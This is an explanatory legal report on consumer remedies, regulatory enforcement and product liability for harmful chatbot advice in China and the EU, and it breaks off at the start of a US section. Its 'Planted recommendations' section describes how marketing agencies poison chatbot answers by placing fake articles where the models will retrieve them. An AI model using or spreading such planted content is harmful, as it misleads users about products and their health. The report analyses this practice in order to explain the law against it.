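Article 39 of the consumer law lists consumers' options, including mediation, complaints to regulators and lawsuits, but doesn't require them to be tried in any order. For a refund, it makes sense to start with the cheapest option. Someone with a serious injury should speak to a lawyer early, because the usual time limit for suing is three years.

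Whichever route they choose, users should first save the full conversation, the advertisement, the receipt and the terms in force at the time, because the provider can later change its web pages. The terms often name the company to pursue. DeepSeek's, for instance, identify the owner and operator as Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd.

The user can next complain through the provider's complaints channel. The complaint should state the error, the harm and the sum claimed, and the user should keep a copy because it establishes when the provider learned of the error. Under Article 48, a business that deliberately delays or unreasonably refuses a justified request for a refund or compensation is also liable for the delay or refusal.

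Consumers may have difficulty reaching a human agent. 紫牛新闻's *中消协点名AI客服、ETC营销等5个“坑”* (2026) describes a woman named Wang who could reach only the manufacturer's AI agent when her electronic lock shut her family out with a six-month-old baby. She waited about 50 minutes and then paid a locksmith 100 yuan. A national standard in force since 1 September 2026 calls for a visible option to reach a person, and for automatic transfer in emergencies that threaten people or property. 经济日报 also describes a woman in Beijing who repeatedly asked for a person without success, then got one five seconds after writing that she would complain to the regulator.

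Zhang Huan, a lawyer quoted in the same article, says a business should compensate a customer who misses a return deadline, or loses more money, because they couldn't reach a person. The same reasoning would help a user if the service kept redirecting their warning about a dangerous answer without resolving it, while others relied on that answer.

### The 12315 line and mediation

Market regulators run 12315, a consumer hotline and online platform. A user can file a complaint, which asks officials to help settle a dispute, or a report, which alleges that a business broke the law. Someone misled by a false claim about a service's accuracy may want to file both. Article 46 gives the authority seven working days to deal with a complaint and inform the consumer, though a settlement can take much longer. Officials may decide that a wrong answer about a mushroom is outside their remit, in which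 case the user can complain to the CAC about the service.

Figures from one city suggest what consumers can get from the 12315 platform. In the first quarter of 2026, the platform in Pingdingshan, Henan, received 4,780 complaints, 1,795 reports and 10,680 enquiries, according to 平顶山市市场监督管理局's *2026年第一季度12315消费维权数据分析报告* (2026). Regulators recovered about 1.05 million yuan for consumers, or roughly 219 yuan per complaint.

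Consumer associations also mediate free of charge, and the national Association runs its own complaints platform, separate from 12315. Article 37 allows them to investigate a complaint and commission an expert appraisal, which might be the only affordable way to get a chatbot tested. They received 985,928 complaints of all kinds nationwide in the first half of 2026 and resolved 567,926, or 58%. They recovered 447 million yuan, an average of 787 yuan per resolved complaint, which is almost exactly the value of the subscription claim without an injury. A provider facing a claim for 300,000 yuan has little reason to settle in mediation, because the mediator can't compel it to pay.

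### Going to court

A consumer can sue in contract or in tort, and the choice affects where the case is heard. A consumer who sues in tort over harm done through the internet can generally do so where they live. A contract claim may be subject to a clause that sends disputes to the provider's home court, but the consumer can have the clause set aside if the provider did not properly draw attention to it.

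An internet court would be convenient, but the user would first need to check that it hears this kind of dispute. Many ordinary courts now also accept online filings. The basic court fee for a claim of up to 10,000 yuan is 50 yuan, so the user can afford to bring the 800-yuan claim. Still, few people will think it worth the time, and nobody is likely to hire a lawyer for it.

Providers can benefit from this. If the health app has a million subscribers, its false advertisement helped bring in 200 million yuan. If one subscriber in a thousand sued and won, the company would pay out 800,000 yuan in total.

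Under Article 47, the national Association and its provincial counterparts can bring public interest litigation against a business that harms many consumers. These suits usually aim to stop the conduct, and an injured user normally has to sue separately to get any money. But a successful public interest suit could solve that user's hardest problem, which is proof, because the facts it establishes generally don't need proving again when a consumer sues over the same conduct. If an association proved that an app regularly gave dangerous doses, every later claimant could use that finding.

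Prosecutors can bring public interest cases too. The Civil Procedure Law lets them act for consumers in food and drug safety cases, but it is unclear whether these include cases about bad advice on food or drugs. The legislature has been working on a separate statute for prosecutors' public interest cases. In June 2026 its Constitution and Law Committee proposed separate lists of permitted fields for suits against businesses and suits against government agencies, and proposed adding the rights of older and disabled people to the list for agencies. Prosecutors could then take action against a regulator that ignored an app giving dangerous advice to older people, but the addition would not by itself let them sue the app's provider.

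## Have regulators punished providers for bad advice?

Chinese regulators have not published any penalty known to be based on inaccurate advice alone. They have taken down thousands of AI products and punished a few companies, but the reasons were missing filings, missing labels, illegal content and false advertising.

### The penalties available

Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers regulators to penalties in other legislation, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and sets no fines of its own. If none of these laws or other legislation sets a penalty for the breach, the regulator can warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can order it to suspend the service. The April 2023 draft included fines of 10,000 to 100,000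 yuan, but the CAC dropped them.

The size of any fine therefore depends on finding another law that fits. The Cybersecurity Law is the main candidate, and its fines rose on 1 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China’s Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) picks out increases for two kinds of breach, and the amended law now sets these ranges:

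| Breach | First finding | Refusal to correct, or a serious case | Gravest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or remove content that the law prohibits | Warning or public criticism, and possibly 50,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan | 2–10 million yuan |
| Neglecting duties to protect a network | Warning, and possibly 10,000–50,000 yuan | 50,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan, for example after a large data leak |

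In the serious content cases, regulators can also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke its licence. For operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, the maximum fine for neglecting their networks rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan, as 方禹 explains in a commentary on the amendments.

Neither row of the table applies to an unintentional mistake about a mushroom. The first covers only content that a law or administrative regulation prohibits, and the second covers attacks, intrusions and leaks. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes the law's new article on AI as affirming state support for the technology, and the article creates no penalty for wrong answers.

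So a provider that did nothing to make its answers more accurate would apparently face a warning and an order to improve, then suspension if it refused or the case was serious. It would not face a fine. Regulators could fine a provider under the separate rules on companion services if its chatbot persuaded a user to stop taking medicine, but they might have no power to fine the provider of a general chatbot for the same advice.

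### Bad advice on the 2025 target list

On 30 April 2025 the CAC announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase focused on AI products and how their providers managed them, and the second on what people made with them. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media policy, lists unregistered services among the targets, along with tutorials for software that "undresses" people in photographs.

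In its launch notice, the CAC also criticised filed AI products that answer questions in fields such as medicine and finance, or for minors, without safety checks designed for those areas. It gave the examples of AI writing prescriptions, inducing people to invest and hallucinating, and mentioned students and patients being misled.

Under that notice, the provider is at fault for the missing safety checks, and the bad answer is evidence that they were missing. The notice also refers to products that answer questions in these fields, without requiring that the provider market them for that purpose. It therefore seems to cover a general chatbot with a filing number, a point that the pre-launch standard leaves open to dispute.

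The published results do not show what came of this. According to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), the first phase removed over 960,000 items of illegal content and dealt with nearly 3,700 accounts and more than 3,500 AI products. MLex's summary mentions cloned voices, swapped faces and poor labelling, but gives no number for prescriptions, investment tips or hallucinations.

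The totals are hard to interpret. TechNode (2025) reported in mid-June that Shanghai alone had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents since late April. If the CAC counted in the same way, Shanghai accounted for 85% of the content and 77% of the products removed nationwide. Shanghai does host some very large platforms, but it seems at least as likely that the two regulators were counting different things.

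### The campaigns of 2026

The CAC's next large action was against people who post AI content. In February 2026 it announced penalties against 13,421 accounts for posting AI-generated material without labels, including invented events and impersonations of public figures, according to TechNode (2026).

A four-month campaign followed on 30 April. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature and muddled, low-grade material that officials call "digital swill" among the campaign's targets. Wang's *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) lists missing registration, inadequate safety reviews, weak content filters, data poisoning and faulty labels as the first phase's targets for AI products. Neither account includes hallucination or AI prescriptions, which the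 CAC had named a year earlier.

| Campaign | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Products dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 | Over 3,500 AI products |
| February 2026 | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | None reported |
| First phase, reported July 2026 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 AI products |
| Update of 2 September 2026 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 websites and apps |

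The September figures come from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). They probably cover only the second phase of the campaign, because the number of removed items is lower than in July and so can't be a running total for the whole campaign. The second phase targeted misuse of the tools, which would explain why the number of accounts rose while the number of products fell.

The 14,000 products in the first phase are also far more than the CAC has ever approved. Its lists held 2,200 filed or registered services at the end of October, according to 国家网信办. Most of the products must therefore have been unlisted apps, or small agents that users build on someone else's platform. The campaign mostly cleared out marginal products, so it is weak evidence of how regulators treat the few chatbots that most people use.

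In response, the providers of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and output, the CAC told Xinhua. Wang reports that DeepSeek added software to detect anomalies in the data it collects. The software is meant to stop manipulation, so it could make answers more reliable.

### Individual cases by ground

Regulators have also published single cases, often without naming the company. The dates below are those of publication.

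| Ground | Date | Service or company | Breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filing or assessment | March 2026 | AI app of a company in Wuxi, Jiangsu | Not registered; no safety assessment | Summoned by the city's internet regulator |
| No filing or assessment | September 2026 | Two question-and-answer websites of a Jiangsu company | No security assessment | Warning; order to correct |
| Illegal content | September 2026 | Websites hosting AI agents | Sexual content, or content harmful to minors | Penalty of an unspecified kind |
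| Missing labels | April 2026 | Three ByteDance products | AI content not properly labelled | Order to comply |
| Missing labels | September 2026 | Chat and image mini-program of a Sichuan company | No visible or embedded labels; no security assessment | Taken offline |
| False advertising | June 2026 | Baifu, a Beijing marketing agency | Invented awards, ratings and market share | Fine of 50,000 yuan |
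| False advertising | October 2026 | A small Shenzhen marketing agency | Invented industry ratings | Fine of 50,000 yuan |
| Inaccurate advice | – | None known | – | – |

MLex reported the Wuxi case in *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026). A summons is a formal meeting where officials tell a company what to fix, and is not itself a penalty.

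The two CAC cases of September 2026 appear in *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a notice of ten cases on data and network security. The Jiangsu company's websites passed users' questions to several other companies' models, a business that the notice calls an "API transfer station". The company had not trained a model itself. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) concludes that a company can't assume that the model's supplier bears all the duties, though not every product that calls a model will need its own assessment. An earlier batch of ten cases, from September 2025, included a similar one about a Zhejiang company's assessment for deep synthesis, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*.

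The CAC fined neither of the two AI providers in the September 2026 notice, though it fined six of the other eight companies and institutions over matters such as weak passwords and face scans. The Jiangsu company received a warning, which is what Article 21 provides for when no other law allows a fine. Losing the mini-program was probably worse for the Sichuan company than a modest fine would have been.

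The ByteDance case shows that regulators do act against large companies. Trivium China (2026) reports that on 28 April the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) named ByteDance's video editor, AI companion app and image generator, Jimeng AI. Claw Times, a minor news site relaying Reuters, reports that the sanction was an order to comply.

The heaviest consequence has been for illegal content, though it came through the criminal courts. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, faces prosecution over pornographic output. The guide also warns that regulators may take down services without a filing, especially if they have many users or generate illegal content.

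Chinese authorities have also acted against AI companies over personal data. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps, including Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, for collecting data beyond what users had authorised or the service needed, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025), a machine-assisted summary of the announcement. Police also penalised an AI company for handling sensitive personal data without first assessing the impact, in a case that 植德律师事务所 listed in September 2025.

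When authorities punish someone for a falsehood made with AI, it is usually the person who spread it. In August 2026 the police publicised 14 cases of rumours about businesses, several of them involving AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man named Xue who used AI tools to fake a video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. Most of those involved in the cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. Xinhua mentions no action against the companies that provided the AI tools.

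### How much the missing cases prove

An inspector can easily establish that a filing number or label is missing by checking the screen, the file's metadata and the CAC's list. To punish a provider for inaccurate advice, the inspector would have to show that the provider's measures were not effective, under rules that set no acceptable error rate, and even then might be able to issue only a warning. A regulator with thousands of products to check has good reason to choose the easier cases.

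But the published cases are a selection. The Administrative Penalty Law requires authorities to publish only those decisions that have a certain social impact, and the CAC calls its examples "typical cases", chosen to show other companies what to avoid. It has not published a full list of AI penalties, so outsiders cannot tell what share involved wrong answers. A local office might have warned a health app about its dosage advice without announcing it. Officials can also telephone a provider and tell it to block an answer without opening a case.

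The lack of a published case about bad advice is still weak evidence about regulators' priorities. Regulators use typical cases to warn companies, and one about a chatbot that prescribed the wrong drug would have been an obvious choice after the 2025 notice. Either they had no suitable case or they preferred to warn companies about something else. This does not mean they consider bad advice lawful, and a provider would be unwise to assume so.

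### Planted recommendations

Regulators have come closest to punishing bad advice in cases where somebody planted it. People plant it through generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting chatbots to mention a client's brand. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reported that state television exposed abuse of GEO in its annual consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026.

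北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes how an agency gets a client's brand into chatbot answers. The agency and client agree on which chatbots to target and which questions matter, such as "which health bracelet should I buy?". The agency then writes articles about the product, places them on websites where the chatbots are likely to find them, and asks the questions again. If the brand was absent before and now appears with the expected description, the agency has basically done its job.

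These practices can be honest, but they become abusive when the articles contain invented reviews, rankings or experts. In one exposed example, a chatbot's recommendations included a smart bracelet that did not exist, and in another a fictitious expert appeared as a doctor at a leading hospital. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, compares the method to giving the model a doctored reference room. When the model searches for material, a neatly formatted claim that appears many times, seemingly from many sources, can look like a consensus. CGTN (2026) reports that some agencies also plant false information about a client's competitors.

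This can harm a buyer's health as well as waste their money. 北京青年报 reports that makers of health and physiotherapy products are among the more eager customers, because margins are high and industry standards are immature. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a blood pressure monitor may be shown an advertisement that looks like neutral advice. If they buy the monitor and it reads too low, they may go without treatment.

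The two fines in the table went to agencies. Officials in Beijing's Chaoyang district inspected Baifu on 21 May and found six plaques on its office wall with titles such as "China's famous brand". Baifu had paid 2,400 yuan for them, according to National Business Daily's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026). Its website displayed an invented AI search result that gave it a score of 99.6 and a 49% market share. Baifu used Doubao, Yuanbao and other AI tools to write promotional articles for clients, then placed them through media brokers, without checking whether they were true, to reach the top three or five in AI results.

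The Shenzhen agency had built a system to test which kinds of content chatbots were more likely to use, and had spread made-up industry ratings across several social platforms, according to ITHome's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). Both regulators relied on Article 9 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which forbids false or misleading commercial publicity, and on rules about online unfair competition.

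Neither account mentions a penalty for a seller that hired the agency or for a chatbot provider. The Beijing regulator considered that the conduct had interfered with the normal operation of AI search products, which makes the providers look more like victims than offenders. Much of the Beijing case also concerned Baifu's claims about itself. Baifu said afterwards that the matter involved only its own publicity and had not harmed any customer's interests. It did not mention people who might have asked a chatbot for advice and received one of its articles.

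Chen and Zhu (2026), two competition lawyers at Nankai University, would spread responsibility more widely. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, they argue that a seller should normally bear the main responsibility if it ordered the false claims or knew of them and let them continue. The agency would be responsible for data it made up itself, or for knowingly helping a client to deceive. The AI provider should not be fully liable merely because its model cited a false article, but it could not avoid responsibility by calling its technology neutral. Its responsibility would depend on how much control it had, what it knew and what harm resulted. They suggest that providers check sources in high-risk fields and show users where an answer came from.

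Chen and Zhu also explain why agencies are easier to punish than providers. False publicity is an offence even if no chatbot repeated it and no buyer believed it, so the regulator needs only the false article as evidence. Proving that an agency disrupted a chatbot is harder because the chatbot may name the brand in answer to a question one day and not the next. They recommend testing repeatedly over time and recording what the agency posted and when. They also doubt that a model citing false information counts as disruption by itself, which somewhat weakens the Beijing regulator's reasoning.

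A planted claim can be improper even if it is true. *论生成式引擎优化的经济法规制* (葛江虬, 2026) proposes judging generative engine optimisation (GEO) by truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality, and applying the existing duty to label advertisements. Readers can recognise a sponsored link beside search results, but they cannot tell when a sentence in a chatbot's answer came from a paid article.

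CGTN reports that the market regulator had already named AI-generated advertising as a major challenge in its priorities for 2026. Lawyers at GALA, an international network of advertising law firms, expected the programme to lead to years of enforcement, as a similar exposé of targeted advertising had a decade earlier. So far, two fines of 50,000 yuan have not ended the trade. 北京青年报 found that by June the exposure had brought the trade new attention, and agencies had started to describe their work as improving a brand's "cognitive accuracy" in AI models.

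Fining the agency doesn't remove the advice either, because copies of the article may remain on other websites and a chatbot may keep citing them after the original is gone. Chen and Zhu propose that the agency ask those sites to delete their copies, and that the provider be required to act once it discovers illegal content. Until the provider acts, people who ask about blood pressure monitors may get the same recommendation.

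## How would EU law treat the same case?

In the EU, the user who ate the poisonous mushroom might win compensation without proving that the provider was careless, if a court treats the chatbot's false answer as a defect in software rather than as information. If the court treats it as information, the user has to prove fault under national law and is in much the same position as in China.

The no-fault rule comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces the 1985 directive. Suppose the user lives in Germany and asks the same free, general-purpose chatbot the same question.

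### Which chatbots the Directive covers

Article 4 defines software as a product. According to recital 13, this includes AI systems, even those people use only through the cloud. (Recitals are the numbered reasons before the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but create no rules of their own.) A free chatbot also counts if a company supplies it in the course of business. The Hangzhou court's argument that a chatbot is a service would therefore be weak in the EU.

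The Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which excluded the day itself, to "after 8 December" (Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026)). Chatbots launched earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

A big update can bring an old chatbot under the new rules, because under recital 40 a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied. Unless product safety law sets another test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. Replacing the chatbot's model in 2027 might meet this test, though the provider could argue that it had planned for new models from the start.

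### How far the member states have got

A directive binds member states, which must each write it into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, shows how far they had got by late summer, less than four months before the 9 December deadline.

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
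| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Austria took comments on a draft until 12 November, but as of 4 December no government bill was before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Courts there must read existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, which may not be far if that law covers only physical goods.

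### What makes software defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers what the public in general may expect, not what the particular user expected. It takes into account how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and whether the product can keep learning after launch. People foreseeably ask chatbots what is safe to eat, so the provider could not defend itself by saying that it never advertised its chatbot for advice on mushrooms.

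Warnings help a provider less than they seem to in China. Under recital 31, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A general notice under the chat window that answers may be wrong is therefore unlikely to excuse a provider whose chatbot calls a death cap edible, though a specific warning beside the answer could still affect how much safety people are entitled to expect. Article 15 also stops the provider from excluding its liability in the user agreement.

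A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the user can't win just by showing that rival chatbots refuse to identify mushrooms.

The provider can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Wagner (2026), a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, writes that he knows of no case in 40 years in which this defence succeeded for a German manufacturer. It would hardly help a chatbot provider anyway, for the same reason that the similar defence in China would hardly help there. The provider also cannot argue that a later update introduced the defect if it controlled that update. This rule settles the case of the handheld scanner that fails after an update, which is difficult to decide under Chinese law.

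If an app business built the chatbot on another company's defective model, both companies are liable, and the user can claim the full amount from either. Chinese judges, by contrast, are to divide liability reasonably among the companies involved.

### What the user can recover

The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and to private data. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, and Germany allows it. The user's own carelessness can reduce the award, as in China.

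The Directive does not cover pure economic loss. The person who bought a worthless share on a chatbot's advice would get no compensation under it, and neither would Liang, the man in the Hangzhou case, even if he had really missed his chance to apply to the university.

In Germany, the user's health insurer would normally pay the hospital bill and then take over that part of the claim, as Article 5 allows. This could matter a good deal because an insurer that pays for many poisonings has the money and the motive to bring a test case, which a single patient may lack.

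### Getting at the provider's evidence

The user still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But the Directive makes this easier in two ways.

Under Article 9, a claimant can ask the court to order disclosure after presenting enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The conversation, the medical records and an expert's repeated tests of the chatbot might well be enough. The provider would then have to hand over relevant evidence, such as results from its own tests of the chatbot on mushrooms, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential.

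According to Wagner, the German bill gives claimants no right to disclosure before they sue, and none against third parties. A user who sues only the app business may therefore fail to get test results that the model's developer holds. Countries also differ on what a court can order. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the law firm Covington, updated in August 2026, reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's draft covers only how a company presents the evidence it already has.

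The second form of help is a set of presumptions, which the provider can rebut. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if:

- the provider fails to disclose evidence as it must,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A user could argue that a chatbot calling a death cap edible is an equally obvious malfunction. The provider would answer that its chatbot wrote a plausible reply, as it was built to do.

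The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, typically because the technology is complex. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and adds that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. If 14 out of 20 repeated tests gave the same deadly answer, a German court might presume a defect without learning why the model made the mistake.

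### The horseradish case

All of this helps the user only if the Directive applies to what a chatbot tells people. Recital 13, which includes AI systems among products, also states that "information is not, however, to be considered a product" and excludes the content of digital files, such as media files and e-books.

The idea behind this exclusion comes from a lawsuit over an Austrian newspaper column. On 31 December 2016 the *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused her severe pain, and she sued the publisher.

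The newspaper reader lost her product liability claim, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). The Court reasoned that a product is defective because of its own characteristics, such as its presentation and use. The advice was a service, and the newspaper was only its medium, with no defect as a physical object. The Court added that services needed separate legislation and cited a 1990 proposal that never became law. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

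### Is a false answer a defect or just information?

Wagner applies the horseradish case to chatbots. He concludes that product liability does not apply when a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice, even if someone's health suffers. He admits that part of the Court's reasoning is now weaker, because the new Directive covers some digital services that the old one did not, but he thinks recital 13 leads to the same result. The explanatory notes to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), repeat the exclusion of information. Their examples are also media files and e-books, not chatbots.

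Wagner also supports the exclusion on policy grounds. He argues that a court that asks only whether a product is defective cannot properly weigh freedom of information against the protection of personality rights. That is a good reason to keep defamation out of product liability, but a weaker one in the mushroom case, because the Directive doesn't cover harm to reputation and few people would defend a right to receive false statements about death caps. The better policy argument is that providers facing no-fault liability might refuse all questions about health.

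The text of the Directive also supports the opposite reading. Unlike the text of an e-book, a chatbot's answer does not exist until the program runs, and recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. On this view, the user's complaint is that the provider supplied a program that tells people to eat poisonous mushrooms and has no safeguard against it, rather than that one sentence was wrong.

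The horseradish case can be distinguished from this one. Correcting "hours" to "minutes" would not have changed the newspaper as an object, but a provider that wants better answers about mushrooms has to change the software, by retraining the model or adding a filter.

Some of the Directive's examples are products that only inform people. A smoke alarm is defective if it fails to give a warning. Traffic data can count as a component of a navigation system, and wrong traffic data usually harms drivers only if they act on it. It would be odd if a company were liable for these but never for an app made to tell people which mushrooms are poisonous.

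This wider reading could make the rule that information is not a product meaningless for chatbots, because almost any false answer can be redescribed as a failure of the program that wrote it. A court might avoid this by limiting liability to software with a specific safety function. Product liability would then cover the foraging app but probably not the general chatbot, and the argument for it in China is strongest in roughly the same cases.

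For a general chatbot, the narrow reading looks more likely to win for now, because the plain words of the recital and a precedent support it. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. It ruled in the horseradish case almost four and a half years after the column appeared, so a ruling on a chatbot launched in 2027 could easily take until the early 2030s.

### If the user has to prove fault

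The Directive does not affect claims based on fault. In Germany, Section 823 of the Civil Code requires anyone who carelessly injures another person's body or health to compensate them. The user would have to show that the provider breached a duty of care, and the arguments about warnings and simple safeguards would be much the same as in China. Under Section 675, giving advice does not by itself make a person liable to someone who follows it, but they can still be liable in tort or under a contract.

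German law may ease the user's burden of proof. In a 1968 case about a contaminated vaccine for chickens, the Federal Court of Justice required the manufacturer to show that it was not at fault. Wagner regards this judgment as the origin of German producer liability. The case concerned a defective physical product, so a court that sees the chatbot's answer as mere information might not extend the rule to it.

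German courts have so far dealt mainly with false AI answers about the claimant. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Grok's account on the social network X had falsely stated that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money. The court treated this as a statement of fact and held xAI responsible because the company had made the statement its own by publishing it on an account it ran.

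The reasoning resembles the Nanjing ruling against Baidu, which also treated the provider as the source of its model's words. This reasoning would only partly help the mushroom user. Like xAI, the provider of the mushroom answer could not blame the software. But compensation under Section 823 requires proof of carelessness, while an injunction against repeating a false statement does not. The answer about Campact was also public, while the mushroom answer appeared in a private conversation. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai describes courts in China, Germany and the United States as increasingly holding providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations. So far, that responsibility is clearer when an AI defames someone than when it gives someone harmful advice.

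### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive would have helped people who sue over AI under national fault law by giving them access to evidence and a presumption about causation. Without it, each country's ordinary rules on proof apply, so a user in one member state may win a case that a user in another would lose.

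The proposal would have given the mushroom user only limited help. Its right to evidence would have applied only to high-risk systems, a category that does not include general chatbots. The claimant would still have had to establish fault, and the presumption covered only the causal link between that fault and the AI system's output. The recitals also excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then decided what to do, a description that fits the mushroom case almost exactly.

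Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the proposal. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed another Socialist member, Brando Benifei, about the gaps the withdrawal left. A revived proposal would help people who follow bad advice only if its drafters dropped the exception that excluded them from the original.

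### What the AI Act adds

Kokalari's answer does not address the point about compensation, because the AI Act gives injured people no right to it. The Act regulates companies, and any fines go to public authorities. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

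Three groups of duties could matter to a chatbot:

| Duties | What they require | Use to the mushroom user |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Very little, as the user already knew |
| General-purpose models | Document the model and inform businesses that build on it; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce systemic risks | Some, as the documents could become evidence |
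| High-risk systems | Manage risks, keep records and reach an appropriate level of accuracy | None for a general chatbot |

Only the duties for high-risk systems directly require accuracy, and the EU has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and exam marking, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot that answers a question about mushrooms falls into neither group, but an app that diagnoses patients might.

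For such an app, the Act could help a claimant indirectly. If a provider breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred, Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive lets the court presume a defect. Wagner notes that Article 7 seems to go further and treat the same breach as a defect in itself. These can't both be right, and he expects the Court of Justice to settle the question. Breaking the transparency rule would not trigger the presumption in the mushroom case, because requiring providers to tell users that a chatbot is a machine isn't meant to prevent poisoning.

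### Germany and China compared

| | China | Germany, under EU and national law |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Usually filing or registration with the CAC or its local office | None for a general chatbot |
| Basis of liability | Fault | No fault needed if the answer is a software defect; otherwise fault |
| Damage | Injury; lost money is hard to recover; punitive damages are possible | Injury, property and private data under the Directive; lost money is hard to recover; no punitive damages |
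| Proof | The user proves fault, with some help from the court | The user proves a defect, with disclosure and presumptions; these do not extend to fault claims |

The difference in approval matters less to an injured user than one might expect, because China's checks hardly test whether advice is accurate. The Chinese user benefits mainly from the records that a filing creates.

The two systems treat lost money similarly. Section 823 protects life, health and property but not wealth as such, the same distinction the Hangzhou court drew in Liang's case. A user who paid for the service may have a contract claim in either country. China is more generous to users when a provider knew about a dangerous defect, because it then allows punitive damages.

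A German user could gain the most on proof. A Chinese user has to ask the judge to use a general power over withheld evidence, whereas the Directive gives the German user a right to disclosure once the claim is plausible. If the Court of Justice decides that a chatbot's answer is only information, the German user loses both that right and the no-fault rule.

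## How would US law treat the same case?

In the United States, the user who ate the poisonous mushroom could sue the provider for negligence and for supplying a defective product, but courts have not settled whether either claim applies to a general chatbot. Most of the relevant law is state law, so suppose the user lives in California, where many of the suits against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, are pending.

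### The mushroom guide

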